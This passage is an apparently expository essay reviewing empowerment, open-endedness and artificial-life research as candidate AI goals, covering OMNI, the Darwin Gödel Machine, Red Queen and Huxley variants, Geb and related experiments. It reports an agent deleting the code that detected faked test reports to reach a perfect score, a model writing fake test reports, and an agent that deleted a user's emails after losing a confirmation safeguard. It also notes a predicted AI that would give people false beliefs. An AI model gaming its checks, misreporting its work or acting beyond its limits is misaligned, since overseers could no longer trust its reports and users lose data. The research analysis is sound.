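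Heitzig and Potham also predict informally that the AI would follow social norms and usually divide resources equally. They expect that it might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them cooperate. For example, everyone might keep an agreement because the AI had told them, wrongly, that everyone else would. They are unsure whether this is a fault, since it would happen only when it increased human power as they measure it.

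Their experiment was much simpler than the theory. A robot shared a small grid with one simulated person behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. This supports the idea that concern for someone's options can produce useful help. The experiment did not test the fairness term, which has no effect with only one person. Heitzig and Potham call for trials with real people and for independent attempts to find flaws.

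### Promises

Some people want fewer options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child and so has far fewer places to go on holiday. They don't want an assistant to stand in the family's way, but they acknowledge that one that maximizes empowerment could do so.

A monastic vow is a harder case, because closing off other lives is part of its purpose. Suppose a woman has eight possible ways to live, which give her 3 bits of empowerment, and the vow would be a ninth that permanently ruled out the rest. An AI adds up her empowerment over two equally long periods. If it keeps the vow out of reach, the total is 6 bits. If it makes the vow available, she has 3.17 bits in the first period, then either 3.17 in the second or none if she has taken the vow. Making the vow available therefore scores higher only if the chance that she takes it is below about 11%, so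 the AI would offer it only to people who are unlikely to want it.

Defenders can answer that many promises increase a person's options. A binding contract lets a borrower buy a house, because nobody would lend the money without one. This is true of promises people make to get something in return, but not of vows they value for their own sake.

Another answer, from Heitzig and Potham, is that their AI eventually obeys even an irreversible command, because refusing forever would take the choice away. They derived this from a model in which the AI gives no weight to the future, so the loss of later options doesn't affect its decision. An AI that cared about long-term power would have to weigh that loss, as in the example of the vow.

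### Children

Myers and colleagues compare a good assistant to a good parent, who helps a child to flourish without dictating the outcome. Whether empowerment leads to good parenting depends on how far ahead the AI looks. An AI that considered only the next few minutes would let a toddler roam freely in the kitchen. One that considered the next twenty years would insist on school, which limits a child's choices now but provides many more later. It might also insist that a teenager continue piano lessons they had long hated.

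The formula for menus is more encouraging. For a child with b = 1, it gives about two options, much as a parent might offer a red cup or a blue one. But the same formula applies to adults, so the AI would offer fewer options to anyone it judged to be a poor decision-maker, such as a person with dementia or someone whose choices it didn't understand. Most societies set an age at which people gain the right to make their own mistakes. The formula has no such threshold, so adults would keep their freedom only while the AI rated their judgement highly enough.

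### Many options and a miserable life

Pain that leaves a person able to act does not reduce their empowerment. If two people can each bring about 1,000 different futures, both have 9.97 bits of empowerment, even if one would be in pain in every future and the other in none.

The usual reply is that people with options can use them to escape from misery. This is often true, and it is one reason freedom is valuable, but at least one of the options has to lead out of the misery. The measure gives an AI little reason to provide such an option. If someone can already reach 1,000 goals with certainty, making freedom from pain reachable as well adds log₂(1,001/1,000) = 0.0014 bits. Making 100 new flavours of ice cream available adds 0.14 bits, about a hundred times as much. Heitzig and Potham's formula treats all goals alike by design, so that the AI doesn't have to judge which of them matter.

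One suggested compromise is for the AI to gradually learn what people want and give more weight to the goals they are likely to have. The option of relieving pain would then count for much more than the option of another flavour. But the AI would have to infer people's wishes, and researchers turned to empowerment to avoid this.

### Options that threaten others

Heitzig and Potham expect their AI to be especially reluctant to provide the means of harming other people. A weapon, for example, gives its owner new options but may end someone else's, and the victim's loss weighs heavily in the fair total.

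The AI's reluctance depends on the numbers. Suppose two people have 3 bits each. A weapon would raise its owner to 4 bits, and using it would leave the other person with 0. If ξ, η and ρ are all 1 and the AI looks only at the outcome, it hands over the weapon whenever the chance of its use is below 7%. With ξ = 2, the threshold falls to 1.2%. Few people would accept a risk of 7%, and many would reject 1.2% if the owner gained only one bit. By choosing ξ, a designer would be deciding how much danger one person may impose on another, although ξ might look like a technical setting.

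Musk's limit, that people may do what they want unless they infringe on others, would rule out using the weapon, whatever the effect on the total number of options. But counting options can't determine what counts as infringement. Building a house blocks a neighbour's view, opening a shop may ruin a competitor, and ending a marriage closes off a future that the other partner wanted. Each of these takes options from someone, yet most people think that only some such losses violate anyone's rights. To tell which ones do, an AI that followed Musk's rule would need an account of rights in addition to its measure of freedom.

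## Open-endedness as the goal

An open-ended system has to keep producing things that are new to an observer and that the observer can still learn from. Biological evolution and human technology are the usual examples, and many researchers want to build software that does the same. An AI that maximized freedom of action would not necessarily be open-ended, because it could keep every option available and never use any of them.

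Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, argue that any AI able to outperform people at a wide range of tasks must be open-ended. They want open-endedness as a means to useful discoveries, and say that people should guide it towards knowledge that humans can understand and benefit from. The other researchers discussed below also treat it as a means, and none of them propose it as an AI's only final goal. But it is a natural candidate for one, because producing noise does not seem to satisfy it and it is never completed.

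### Two conditions on an observer

In the definition given by Hughes and colleagues, a system produces a series of artifacts and an observer tries to predict them. The artifacts could be aircraft designs, scientific papers or strategies for a game. After seeing the first t artifacts, the observer predicts artifact T, and the loss ℓ(t, T) measures how wrong the prediction is. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions, in which E means an average over chance:

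- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnability: for every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Novelty means that if the observer stopped learning today, the series would always contain something harder to predict further ahead. Learnability means that seeing more of the series always improves the observer's predictions of the rest. For example, a student who knows only Newton's mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, but studying each theory would help the student predict the next.

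The noisy television fails to be open-ended in one of two ways. If its pictures always follow the same distribution, the observer soon learns it, and after that no picture is harder to predict than any other. If someone keeps switching the television to a new distribution chosen at random, the pictures can keep surprising the observer, but learning the earlier distributions doesn't help the observer predict the later ones.

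However, noise passes if it accumulates. Suppose a machine keeps tossing a coin and after each toss prints the whole record so far on a new page. An observer who knows this rule and has seen page 5 can predict the first 5 tosses on page 20 but has to guess the other 15, which gives a loss of 15 bits.

| Pages seen | Loss on page 10 | Loss on page 20 | Loss on page 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 bits | 20 bits | 100 bits |
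| 5 | 5 bits | 15 bits | 95 bits |
| 9 | 1 bit | 11 bits | 91 bits |

The loss increases along each row, which satisfies novelty, and decreases down each column, which satisfies learnability. Both patterns continue forever if the observer has enough memory, so the machine is open-ended even though its output is worthless.

Hughes and colleagues respond to such cases by saying that the choice of loss function determines what counts as interesting, so someone who doesn't care about coin tosses would choose a function that ignores them. This is reasonable for a scientist studying a system. But for a designer choosing an AI's final goal, it means the two inequalities can't separate a valuable series from a pointless one, and the observer has to make that distinction.

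### Why a finite game runs out

A game such as noughts and crosses has a finite number of positions, and so a finite number of fixed strategies. An observer who has stopped learning can assign only a finite number of losses to them. Once the strategy with the largest loss has appeared, nothing later can be harder to predict, so the game no longer meets the requirement of novelty. Go has far more strategies than anyone could try, but their number is also finite, so it would eventually fail the requirement too.

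Real systems stop producing novelty much sooner. Google DeepMind's AdA, an agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world, could practise on 25 billion task variants, but its gains in new abilities began to level off after about a month of training. Hughes and colleagues describe AdA as open-ended only over that period, and they expect a larger agent in a richer world to keep gaining new abilities for longer.

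An AI that wanted to remain open-ended forever would need room for ever larger artifacts. The definition only classifies a system as open-ended or not, so the AI would also need a way to rank systems that all eventually run out. An obvious choice is to rank them by how long they last. One extra gigabyte of memory lets the observer of the coin machine follow 8 billion more pages. Under this ranking, the highest-scoring state would contain as much memory as the AI could build, much as it would for an AI that maximized its own empowerment.

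### Whose observer should the AI use?

The same series can be open-ended for one observer and not for another. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse can't learn from the designs, an engineering student can, and an alien with vast knowledge of aircraft already knows them all. The strategies that DeepMind's AlphaGo discovered in training were new to professional Go players, who improved by studying them. An observer who already knew the perfect strategy would have found nothing new in them, while an average player would eventually have stopped understanding them.

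Hughes and colleagues give human observers priority in AI research, especially for safety. If an AI's goal refers to a human observer, the AI has a reason to keep that person alive and able to learn. It also has a reason to explain its work, since a series that nobody can follow is no longer learnable. This goal only requires people to be interested in what the AI produces, which seems easier to guarantee than the requirement in Musk's argument that people be interesting.

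This still gives people little protection. The definition requires only one observer, who could be a miserable prisoner as long as they paid attention. Hughes and colleagues point out that someone who reads ever harder Wikipedia articles will eventually forget the earlier material needed to understand the later ones. An AI could solve this problem by replacing the observer with a new one. It might also try to change what the observer finds interesting, perhaps by training someone to care about coin tosses. The definition would rule this out because it requires the loss function to be fixed before the observer knows anything about the system, but people's actual interests change all the time.

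The definition allows an AI to be its own observer. AlphaGo came close to this when it trained against itself, since it had to learn from the new strategies it discovered. If an AI used itself as the observer for its final goal, people would have no role unless they helped to produce artifacts. The AI would also have a reason to prefer itself as the observer, because it could remember more than a person and so keep the series of artifacts going for longer.

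The choice would matter less if all sensible observers eventually agreed. Hughes and colleagues raise this possibility for observers whose predictions approach Solomonoff induction, an ideal prediction method that considers every computable explanation, but they leave the question open. Agreement would make the definition more objective but would also remove the reason to consult humans in particular.

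### The case against objectives

Stanley and Lehman extended the lesson of novelty search to science and society in their 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*. As Hughes and colleagues summarize it, the steps that lead to an ambitious objective often don't resemble the objective, so a search that keeps only what looks like progress can get stuck. Engineers developed vacuum tubes for radio, and the tubes later made the first electronic computers possible. Someone trying to build a computer in 1850 would have had little reason to study them. Stanley and Lehman recommend collecting novel and interesting things as stepping stones, without knowing where they will lead.

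This is a problem for anyone who wants to make open-endedness an objective. If distant objectives mislead a search, then the objective of still making discoveries in a million years should mislead it too. An AI that judged each idea by its expected contribution to that outcome might have rejected the vacuum tube.

A defender can reply that novelty needs no distant target. The AI only has to check whether each new thing differs from what came before and whether something can be learned from it, and a record of the past is enough for both. This avoids the contradiction but doesn't guarantee success, because the two inequalities describe an endless series, and a step that looks interesting today may lead to a dead end. Hughes and colleagues say it would be worth studying whether anyone can optimize directly for open-endedness.

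The case against objectives is about how to find things, and it doesn't settle what is worth finding. Vacuum tubes became a stepping stone to computers because people saw that they could be used for calculation. People can therefore search without a detailed plan and still choose among the results according to their own purposes.

### Language models as judges

An agent that looks for tasks it can learn will find endless dull ones, such as arranging the silverware in slightly different ways. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) used a language model to judge what people would find interesting. They reasoned that such models have been trained on enough human writing to identify what bores people, even though nobody has a formula for it.

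They first tested the idea in Crafter, a simple game similar to Minecraft. They mixed 15 tasks they considered interesting with 90 boring ones, such as collecting a set number of pieces of wood, and 1,023 that were impossible for the agent. One version of the agent practised tasks at random, and another practised those on which its success rate was changing. A third did the same but practised a task only a thousandth as often if GPT-3 classified it as boring. They ran a similar test in BabyAI, a grid world, using GPT-4 to classify the tasks. In a simulated kitchen, GPT-4 generated both the tasks and the code that checked whether the agent had completed them.

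| Tasks learned (median of 10 runs) | Random choice | Changing success rate | With a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, all tasks | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter, interesting tasks | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Kitchen | 0 | 2 | 13 |

In Crafter and BabyAI, the language model did almost as well as a judge that the researchers had programmed with the right answers. This is good evidence that a language model can recognize repetition and keep an agent from wasting time on it. It is weaker evidence that a language model can recognize what is interesting in general, because the researchers had decided in advance which Crafter tasks were interesting. In the kitchen, part of the advantage came from avoiding random tasks that were too difficult.

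The successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), extends the approach to environments that a language model writes in code. The model receives a few related tasks from an archive and proposes a new one. A second judge then compares the proposal with the most similar archived tasks and decides whether it is interestingly new.

No one in the Crafter experiment was trying to fool the judge, but Zhang and colleagues expect any such judge to fail once a system optimizes against it. For example, a task generator trained to produce whatever the judge calls interesting might eventually find tasks that the judge rates highly but everyone else finds boring. There is related evidence from reward models, which are trained to predict human ratings. According to *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026), experiments in 2022 found that optimizing harder against a reward model made true performance worse, even when the model's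 scores had agreed well with true performance at first.

Zhang and colleagues propose that people keep correcting the judge with new ratings. This could work while people can still evaluate what the system produces, but it changes the goal to "produce what people judge interesting". That goal depends on human opinion, so it is less impersonal than it first appeared, and it still doesn't include anyone's welfare.

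### A program that rewrites itself

Jenny Zhang, who led the work on OMNI, also led the development of the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a system that applies open-ended search to its own code. Schmidhuber had earlier described the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so Zhang and colleagues replaced them with tests.

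The system starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to edit software. It then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring but giving every agent some chance.
2. The parent studies records of its own failures and proposes an improvement.
3. The parent edits a copy of its code to make the change.
4. The system tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

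After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the problems in a sample from SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language model stayed the same throughout, so the gains came from better tools and working methods, such as making several attempts and choosing the best. Many of these gains carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the search had not used, the first agent scored 19.0% and the best one 59.5%.

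The archive helped, as Stanley and Lehman would expect. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent did worse than their own parents. A version of the system that always modified its latest agent made less progress, because one bad change held back everything after it.

This is strong evidence for open-ended methods but weaker evidence for open-endedness as a goal. The system selected agents for their scores on a fixed benchmark, where no agent can exceed 100%. Zhang and colleagues also did not let the agents change the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. They suggest that a truly open-ended version would have to change its tasks as well.

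They also found an agent gaming its evaluation. In long conversations, the language model sometimes wrote a fake test report without running any tests. The researchers had the system work on this problem and scored agents by checking for markers that the software recorded whenever the model really used a tool. A marker in the model's own text was a sign of faking. One agent got the perfect score of 2.0 after two modifications by removing the code that recorded the markers, although it was told to leave them alone. The model could still fake its reports, but the check no longer detected them. Another line of agents actually reduced the faking and reached 1.67.

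A change that disables the check gets a high score whether or not the agent meant to cheat, and selection then favours that agent. The researchers found that hiding the checking code from the agents made such cases less common but didn't eliminate them.

### Successors and their judges

Later systems change how the search chooses parents and who judges the results. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes as a successor, rates an agent by the combined success of the agent and its descendants. Suppose one agent solves 4 tasks out of 10 and its two offspring solve 6 and 8, while another solves 5 and its offspring solve 3 and 4. The system is more likely to build on the first agent, despite its lower score, because its family has 18 successes out of 30 against 12. This partly answers the case against objectives, because a search with an objective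 can still value stepping stones if it can observe where they lead.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also let agents rewrite the procedure that generates improvements, which was fixed in the 2025 system. The agents developed features such as a lasting memory and a record of their own performance. Improvement procedures that had evolved on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots then helped with grading Olympiad-level mathematics. Zhang and colleagues say they have not yet shown unbounded or self-accelerating improvement, because their tasks, language models and evaluation methods stayed fixed.

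*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets the judges evolve too. The search runs in stages. In each stage, one judge grades all the agents while other judges compete on examples with known answers, such as human decisions to accept or reject papers. A challenger replaces the current judge only if it does better on those examples, and the system then discards scores that depended on the old judge. On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, the best agent passed 82.1% of the tasks held back for testing, compared with 75.0% for a search with a fixed evaluation.

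When the researchers replaced a judge, they also trained the next one to reject the machine-written papers that the old judge had mistakenly accepted. This produced a reviewer equally strict with human and machine authors. A separate panel accepted 40.5% of the papers by writers evolved under such reviewers, compared with 21.8% for the baseline. The panel also consisted of AI judges, so the result doesn't establish that human readers would have liked the papers more.

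Iacob and colleagues make a good case that a judge can improve while a system optimizes against it. Their method repeatedly compares the judge with something outside the system, such as human decisions or software tests. An AI whose only goal was open-endedness would need a similar check on its judgements of what is interesting. If people supplied that check, the AI would still depend on human judgement. If the AI supplied its own, nothing outside the system would correct its mistakes.

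### Creativity and control

Open-ended search also raises the question of what goals the resulting systems will have. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, distinguish three things that can differ from one another, and illustrate them by treating biological evolution as if someone had designed it to create beneficial intelligence.

| Level | Meaning | In the example |
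|---|---|---|
| Ideal objective | What the designer really wants, including safety | Beneficial intelligence |
| Explicit incentives | What the search rewards | Survival and reproduction |
| Agent incentives | What the resulting agents want | Food, sex and much else |

In ordinary machine learning, designers usually translate the ideal objective directly into an explicit incentive. In open-ended search, the incentive is often a guess about which conditions will lead to something good, so Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer to someone who regulates an economy. This indirect influence is harder to control. Breeders can make foxes tame in about 30 generations, but the cane toads released in Australia caused great ecological damage and failed to control the pests they were meant to eat.

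Ecoffet and colleagues think humans turned out well partly because they don't aim only at reproduction, which evolution selects for. People use birth control, question their own desires and care about love and justice, which would disappear as inefficient if everyone ruthlessly maximized reproduction. This is a strong reason against making open-endedness an AI's terminal goal. An AI that pursued nothing else would resemble a person who wanted only to reproduce, and it would have no reason to keep anything that slowed discovery. If the AI instead developed its own goals, they might be better or worse. Ecoffet and colleagues say much depends on whether there are moral truths that any sufficiently rational agent would discover, which philosophers still dispute.

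In *Position*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026, first released in 2025) argue that safety work must come before open-ended AI agents are deployed. They derive unpredictability from the novelty condition, under which there is always a later artifact that is harder for today's observer to predict. A safety test can therefore become outdated. A system may spend years producing artifacts whose expected harm is below the maximum people will accept, then produce one whose expected harm is above it.

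The conclusion is sensible, but it doesn't follow from novelty alone. The coin machine's output is always unpredictable, yet the machine is harmless because we know that every page will contain only coin tosses. The danger comes from combining novelty with the power to act. Sheth and colleagues describe an agent that lost an instruction to ask for confirmation when its software condensed its memory. It began deleting a user's emails, and the user couldn't stop it remotely. The agent was not fully open-ended, but the incident shows how a safeguard can disappear during a long task.

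Sheth and colleagues also describe a trade-off between safety, speed and novelty, in which improving any two makes the third worse. They don't prove this, and there are likely exceptions. For example, running a search on a better-isolated computer could make it safer without slowing it down. Their practical advice, which is easier to accept, is to test systems throughout their lives, limit how much artifacts may change at each step, and restrict actions in the real world until oversight has caught up. They respond to the view that open-ended agents may learn to cooperate without outside control by pointing out that cooperation in a controlled setting may not last in a freer one.

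Researchers can test some of these concerns on a small scale. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest running an open-ended system for a while, then copying it and letting the copies continue with different random events. If the copies stay similar, designers may be able to predict what the system will produce, but if they diverge widely, control will be much harder. In another proposed test, a novelty search must discover as many behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes a robot into a wall. This is difficult because the search must recognize a dangerous behaviour before trying it.

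## What artificial life experiments show

Anyone who expects good things from evolution left to itself assumes that replication and selection, once started, keep producing new and more complex things. Life on Earth seems to support this assumption, but nobody can rerun its history to see whether it had to go that way. Artificial life researchers can test the assumption by building small evolving systems, mostly in software, and running them repeatedly from the same starting point.

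### RNA that only had to multiply

One of the earliest experiments took place in test tubes and used the genes of Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria. These genes are made of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA. Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967), in *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, mixed the RNA with the enzyme that copies it and the building blocks for new copies. After 20 minutes they moved a small sample into a fresh mixture. They repeated the transfer 74 times, shortening the rounds in stages to 5 minutes, so that each round favoured the molecules the enzyme finished copying first.

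The RNA in the tube didn't have to carry instructions for making new viruses, as it does inside a bacterium, and molecules that had lost some of those instructions took less time to copy. After the fourth transfer, the RNA could no longer produce infectious viruses. By the 74th, it had lost 83% of its length. The total amount of RNA grew 2.6 times as fast as at the start, and because each molecule was 17% as long, the number of molecules grew 2.6 / 0.17 ≈ 15 times as fast.

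Random fragments of the original RNA cannot complete a round of copying, so the short molecule must have kept the parts that the enzyme needs rather than simply decayed. *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution* describes a second experiment with a chemical that hinders copying. After 25 rounds, the RNA had three mutations and resisted the chemical better. Selection could add an ability when conditions in the tube required one, but otherwise it kept only what the RNA needed to be copied.

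*Towards open-ended evolution in self-replicating molecular systems* points out that the RNA did not really replicate itself, since the enzyme copied it. The experimenters supplied fresh enzyme each time, so the RNA could lose its instructions for making part of the enzyme without any disadvantage. A system that had to maintain its own copying machinery might have kept more of its instructions.

### Parasites in a computer's memory

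*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes such a system, Tierra, a simulated computer with room for 60,000 instructions. Ray wrote one ancestor program of 80 instructions that could only copy itself. It measured its own length, reserved a space of that size and wrote the copy there. Tierra gave every program a share of processor time and occasionally flipped a random bit. Once the memory was 80% full, it also deleted programs, mostly old ones and those that made many errors.

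The ancestor marked the parts of its code with short patterns. A single flipped bit could turn the pattern for "copying routine" into the pattern for "end of program". A program with this mutation measured itself as 45 instructions long, and its offspring lacked the copying routine. They could not reproduce alone, but Tierra let programs run one another's code, so they used the copying routine of any complete program nearby. Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions, and other programs then evolved that resisted or exploited them:

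| Program | Instructions | How it reproduces |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | Copies itself |
| Parasite | 45 | Runs a neighbour's copying routine |
| Resistant host | 79 | Copies itself, and the 45-instruction parasite dies out around it |
| New parasite | 51 | Manages to live alongside the resistant host |
| Hyper-parasite | 80 | Captures the processor of any parasite that runs its code |
| Social program | 61 | Relies on similar neighbours to pass control back to it |
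| Cheater | 27 | Sits between social programs and intercepts control |

These unplanned strategies arose because the programs were part of one another's environment. Parasites also helped maintain variety. When Ray started a community with 20 sizes of host and no mutation, only the 8 smallest sizes remained after 30 million instructions. When he added the 45-instruction parasite, 16 sizes remained, including the parasite's.

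Whether the programs grew depended mainly on how Ray allocated processor time. When every program got the same amount, short programs had the advantage, and later runs of this kind produced complete self-replicators of only 22 instructions. When longer programs got extra time, programs usually grew to several hundred instructions and then stopped growing, although in one run they passed 23,000.

Under a neutral setting, programs stayed near 80 instructions for 178 million to 1.44 billion steps, then grew to 400 to 800 instructions within another one or two million. Two communities died out soon after their programs reached 700 to 1,400 instructions, probably because Ray had left the mutation rate unchanged and such long programs could no longer copy themselves accurately.

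Ray called this evolution open-ended, and his programs kept surprising him. But whether they grew longer or shorter depended on the rule for allocating processor time, and length is a poor measure of complexity.

### Small steps that had to pay

Avida is a similar world in which programs can also earn processor time by solving logic problems. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used these problems to measure complexity by what a program could do. They started each population with 3,600 identical programs that could copy themselves but solve none of the problems. The hardest problem, EQU, was to compare two 32-bit strings and output a 1 wherever they matched. The programs had only one logical instruction, and EQU requires at least five uses of it in the right arrangement.

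A program that performed EQU received energy 32 times as fast. Eight simpler functions earned smaller rewards, from 2 to 16 times as fast. The researchers then removed some of the rewards to see which EQU depended on.

| What earned energy | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine functions | 50 | 23 |
| All except one or two of the simpler functions | 360 | 124 |
| EQU alone | 50 | 0 |

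No particular simpler function had to be rewarded for EQU to evolve, but EQU never evolved when none of them was. Too little searching doesn't explain this, since populations rewarded only for EQU tried an average of 21.5 million different programs, compared with 12.2 million for populations rewarded for every function.

Lenski and colleagues traced one successful lineage step by step. EQU appeared at the 111th generation in which an offspring differed from its parent, and it depended on 35 of the program's 60 instructions. The mutation just before it had cut the program's rate of reproduction by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation, EQU disappeared, which showed that EQU depended on a change that had looked like a setback, as Stanley and Lehman would have predicted.

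The researchers anticipate the objection that they rigged the experiment by rewarding useful intermediate steps, and they reply that evolutionary theory requires such steps. This defends Darwin convincingly, but it is less helpful to someone who hopes that complexity will grow by itself, because people wrote the list of nine functions and set the rewards. The rewards multiply, so a program that performed all nine functions received energy 2²⁵, or about 34 million, times as fast as one of the same length that performed none. The family that the researchers traced had all nine by its 306th step. After that, there were no other functions to reward, and a descendant could gain only by copying itself more efficiently.

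### Brains that were good enough

An increase in complexity may come from random change alone, without selection. The first organisms were about as simple as they could be, so random change would have made some of their descendants more complex. In *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity*, Yaeger, Griffith and Sporns (2011) separated the effects of selection from those of random change in Polyworld, a simulated world where agents with small neural networks move, eat, fight and mate.

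They measured the complexity of each agent's neural activity with the formula

C(X) = H(X) − Σ H(xᵢ | X − xᵢ)

H(X) is the entropy of the whole network, and each term in the sum is the uncertainty that remains about neuron i when the states of all the other neurons are known. Ten neurons that switch on and off at random, independently of one another, have C = 10 − 10 = 0. Ten that always copy one another have C = 1 − 0 = 1. If nine are independent and the tenth is on only when an even number of them are on, the states of any nine determine the state of the remaining one, so C = 9 − 0 = 9. C is therefore high for networks whose parts do different things but still depend on one another.

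The researchers ran ten worlds with natural selection. They then repeated each one with births and deaths at the same moments, but chose at random which agents reproduced and which died. For about 4,000 time steps, complexity rose faster under selection. The agents at the start could not sustain their numbers, so they had to evolve or die out. Complexity then stopped growing in the worlds with selection. The randomized worlds caught up by about step 7,000 and stayed ahead until the runs ended at step 30,000.

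Once the agents had brains that worked well enough, most changes were harmful, and selection removed them. In seven of the ten worlds, complexity stayed near the level it had reached by then. In the other three it rose again late in the run, apparently because a better survival strategy had spread. Yaeger and colleagues expected that richer worlds with more ways to survive would drive complexity higher, but they had not yet tested this.

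Yaeger and colleagues also tried rewarding complexity directly, which is the closest any of these experiments comes to making it a final goal. In preliminary runs, average complexity reached about 0.9, compared with 0.275 under natural selection and 0.33 under random births and deaths. These highly complex agents spun in circles. Yaeger and colleagues suspect that spinning raised the score by filling the agents' vision with rapidly changing but related images, and they remark that such behaviour would have little value under natural selection. The neural networks were small and the paper gives few details, but the formula was a serious measure from neuroscience, and selecting for it still produced useless behaviour.

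### Counting what lasts

Mark Bedau and Norman Packard proposed evolutionary activity statistics as a common scale for comparing worlds. Program length, logic functions and neural complexity don't provide one, and none of them applies to the fossil record. Evolutionary activity statistics count innovations that last. Each component of an evolving system has a counter that goes up by one for every time step the component exists. A component can be a gene, a whole genotype or a family of species.

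If aᵢ(t) is the counter of component i, and D(t) is the number of components that exist at time t, then

total activity: A(t) = Σ aᵢ(t)

mean activity: Ā(t) = A(t) / D(t)

A component that dies out no longer contributes. Suppose three genes have existed for 100, 40 and 10 steps. The total activity is 150 and the mean is 50. If the oldest gene disappears, the total falls to 50 and the mean to 25. Another statistic, new activity, counts only components that have recently reached an age that suggests they are useful.

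Useless components can also survive for a while by luck. To allow for this, researchers run a "shadow" of the digital world, which has the same number of births and deaths but chooses at random who reproduces and who dies. Only activity above the shadow's level counts as a sign of adaptation. In *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998) applied the statistics to Echo, a model in which agents fight, trade and mate, and to fossils. They found three patterns:

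| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No adaptive activity | Bounded | Zero | Zero | Echo with almost no mutation or almost nothing but mutation |
| 2. Bounded activity | Bounded | Positive | Bounded | Echo at some intermediate settings |
| 3. Unbounded activity | Unbounded | Positive | Bounded | The fossil record |

One set of fossil data covered 7,111 families from all kingdoms of life, and another covered 3,358 families of marine animals. Diversity in the fossil data kept rising over more than 500 million years despite mass extinctions, while diversity in Echo always levelled off.

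The comparison is informative but not quite even. Bedau and colleagues acknowledge that palaeontologists have more fossils from recent periods than from older ones, which can exaggerate the rise. They also had no shadow for the fossil record and assumed that any family that left fossils must have been well adapted. "Unbounded" refers to what happens as time goes to infinity, so a finite record can only suggest that the rise is unbounded.

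### Has any artificial world passed?

In 1998 Bedau and colleagues suspected that no artificial system belonged in the third, unbounded class. According to *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics*, Bedau had applied the statistics to Tierra and Echo, and neither reached that class.

Channon (2006), in *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents*, reported the first success. The system, Geb, is a 20-by-20 grid of squares inhabited by agents that can reproduce, kill, turn and move forward. They are controlled by neural networks that grow according to their genes. Geb has no score, so an agent's success depends entirely on what other agents do. In a typical run of six million steps, mean and total activity kept growing, and new genes kept becoming established. Three of the twenty runs went wrong. In two, the population almost died out, and in the third, a mutation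 spread that made agents turn and attack forever without reproducing.

Channon then looked for faults in the test that Geb had passed. The shadow evolves separately, so it eventually stops resembling the world it is meant to represent. Mean activity can also mislead. In a world limited to ten genes, one gene that never dies adds 0.1 to the mean at every step, even if nothing else lasts. Channon therefore reset the shadow regularly to match the real world, compared the two gene by gene and used the median instead of the mean. Geb passed this version too, and in *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb*, Channon (2019) writes that Geb was still the only system to have done so.

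Geb's success is narrower than "unbounded" suggests. The grid holds at most 400 agents, each with at most 20 neurons, so the number of genes in use can't grow for long. Geb passes because useful genes persist and new ones keep joining them. Channon's 2019 study tests whether raising the limits on the world and the networks makes the most complex individuals more complex, and finds that it does. This is a more reasonable test for a finite computer, but growth with scale can be slow. Channon's 2024 *Editorial Introduction* names a higher order of complexity growth as the most significant remaining challenge.

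*Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) defends the 1998 classification as the best method available, but notes that its statistics don't distinguish new traits that build on earlier ones from new traits that don't. For example, a culture that improved its ships for a thousand years could get similar results to one that kept changing its styles of clothing.

In *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests*, de Pinho and Sinapayen (2026) applied the stricter test to a simulated world of predators and prey whose genes are numbers, such as speed or maximum age. In 20 runs of two million steps, total activity seemed to grow without limit in 8, levelled off in 4 and was unclear in 8. After they corrected for chance, none of the 20 passed, and hardly any new genes proved useful. The researchers judged the curves by eye and suggest that counting species instead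 of genes might give a different result.

They would like to see an open-ended artificial system because it might generate ideas for art and science. But they add in a footnote, "We do not endorse innovation as an end". They value innovation when it makes the lives of sentient beings less painful and perhaps more interesting.

*Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) observes that most artificial evolutionary systems reach a plateau in complexity. Too little computing power might be part of the reason. *JaxLife* (2024) describes simulated agents that evolved simple communication, tool use and a kind of agriculture, and investigates how complexity changes with the amount of computation. Larger worlds may well produce more complexity, but experiments with Avida and Polyworld suggest that they will also need new ways for the extra complexity to be useful.

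### Replicators from noise and judges made of networks

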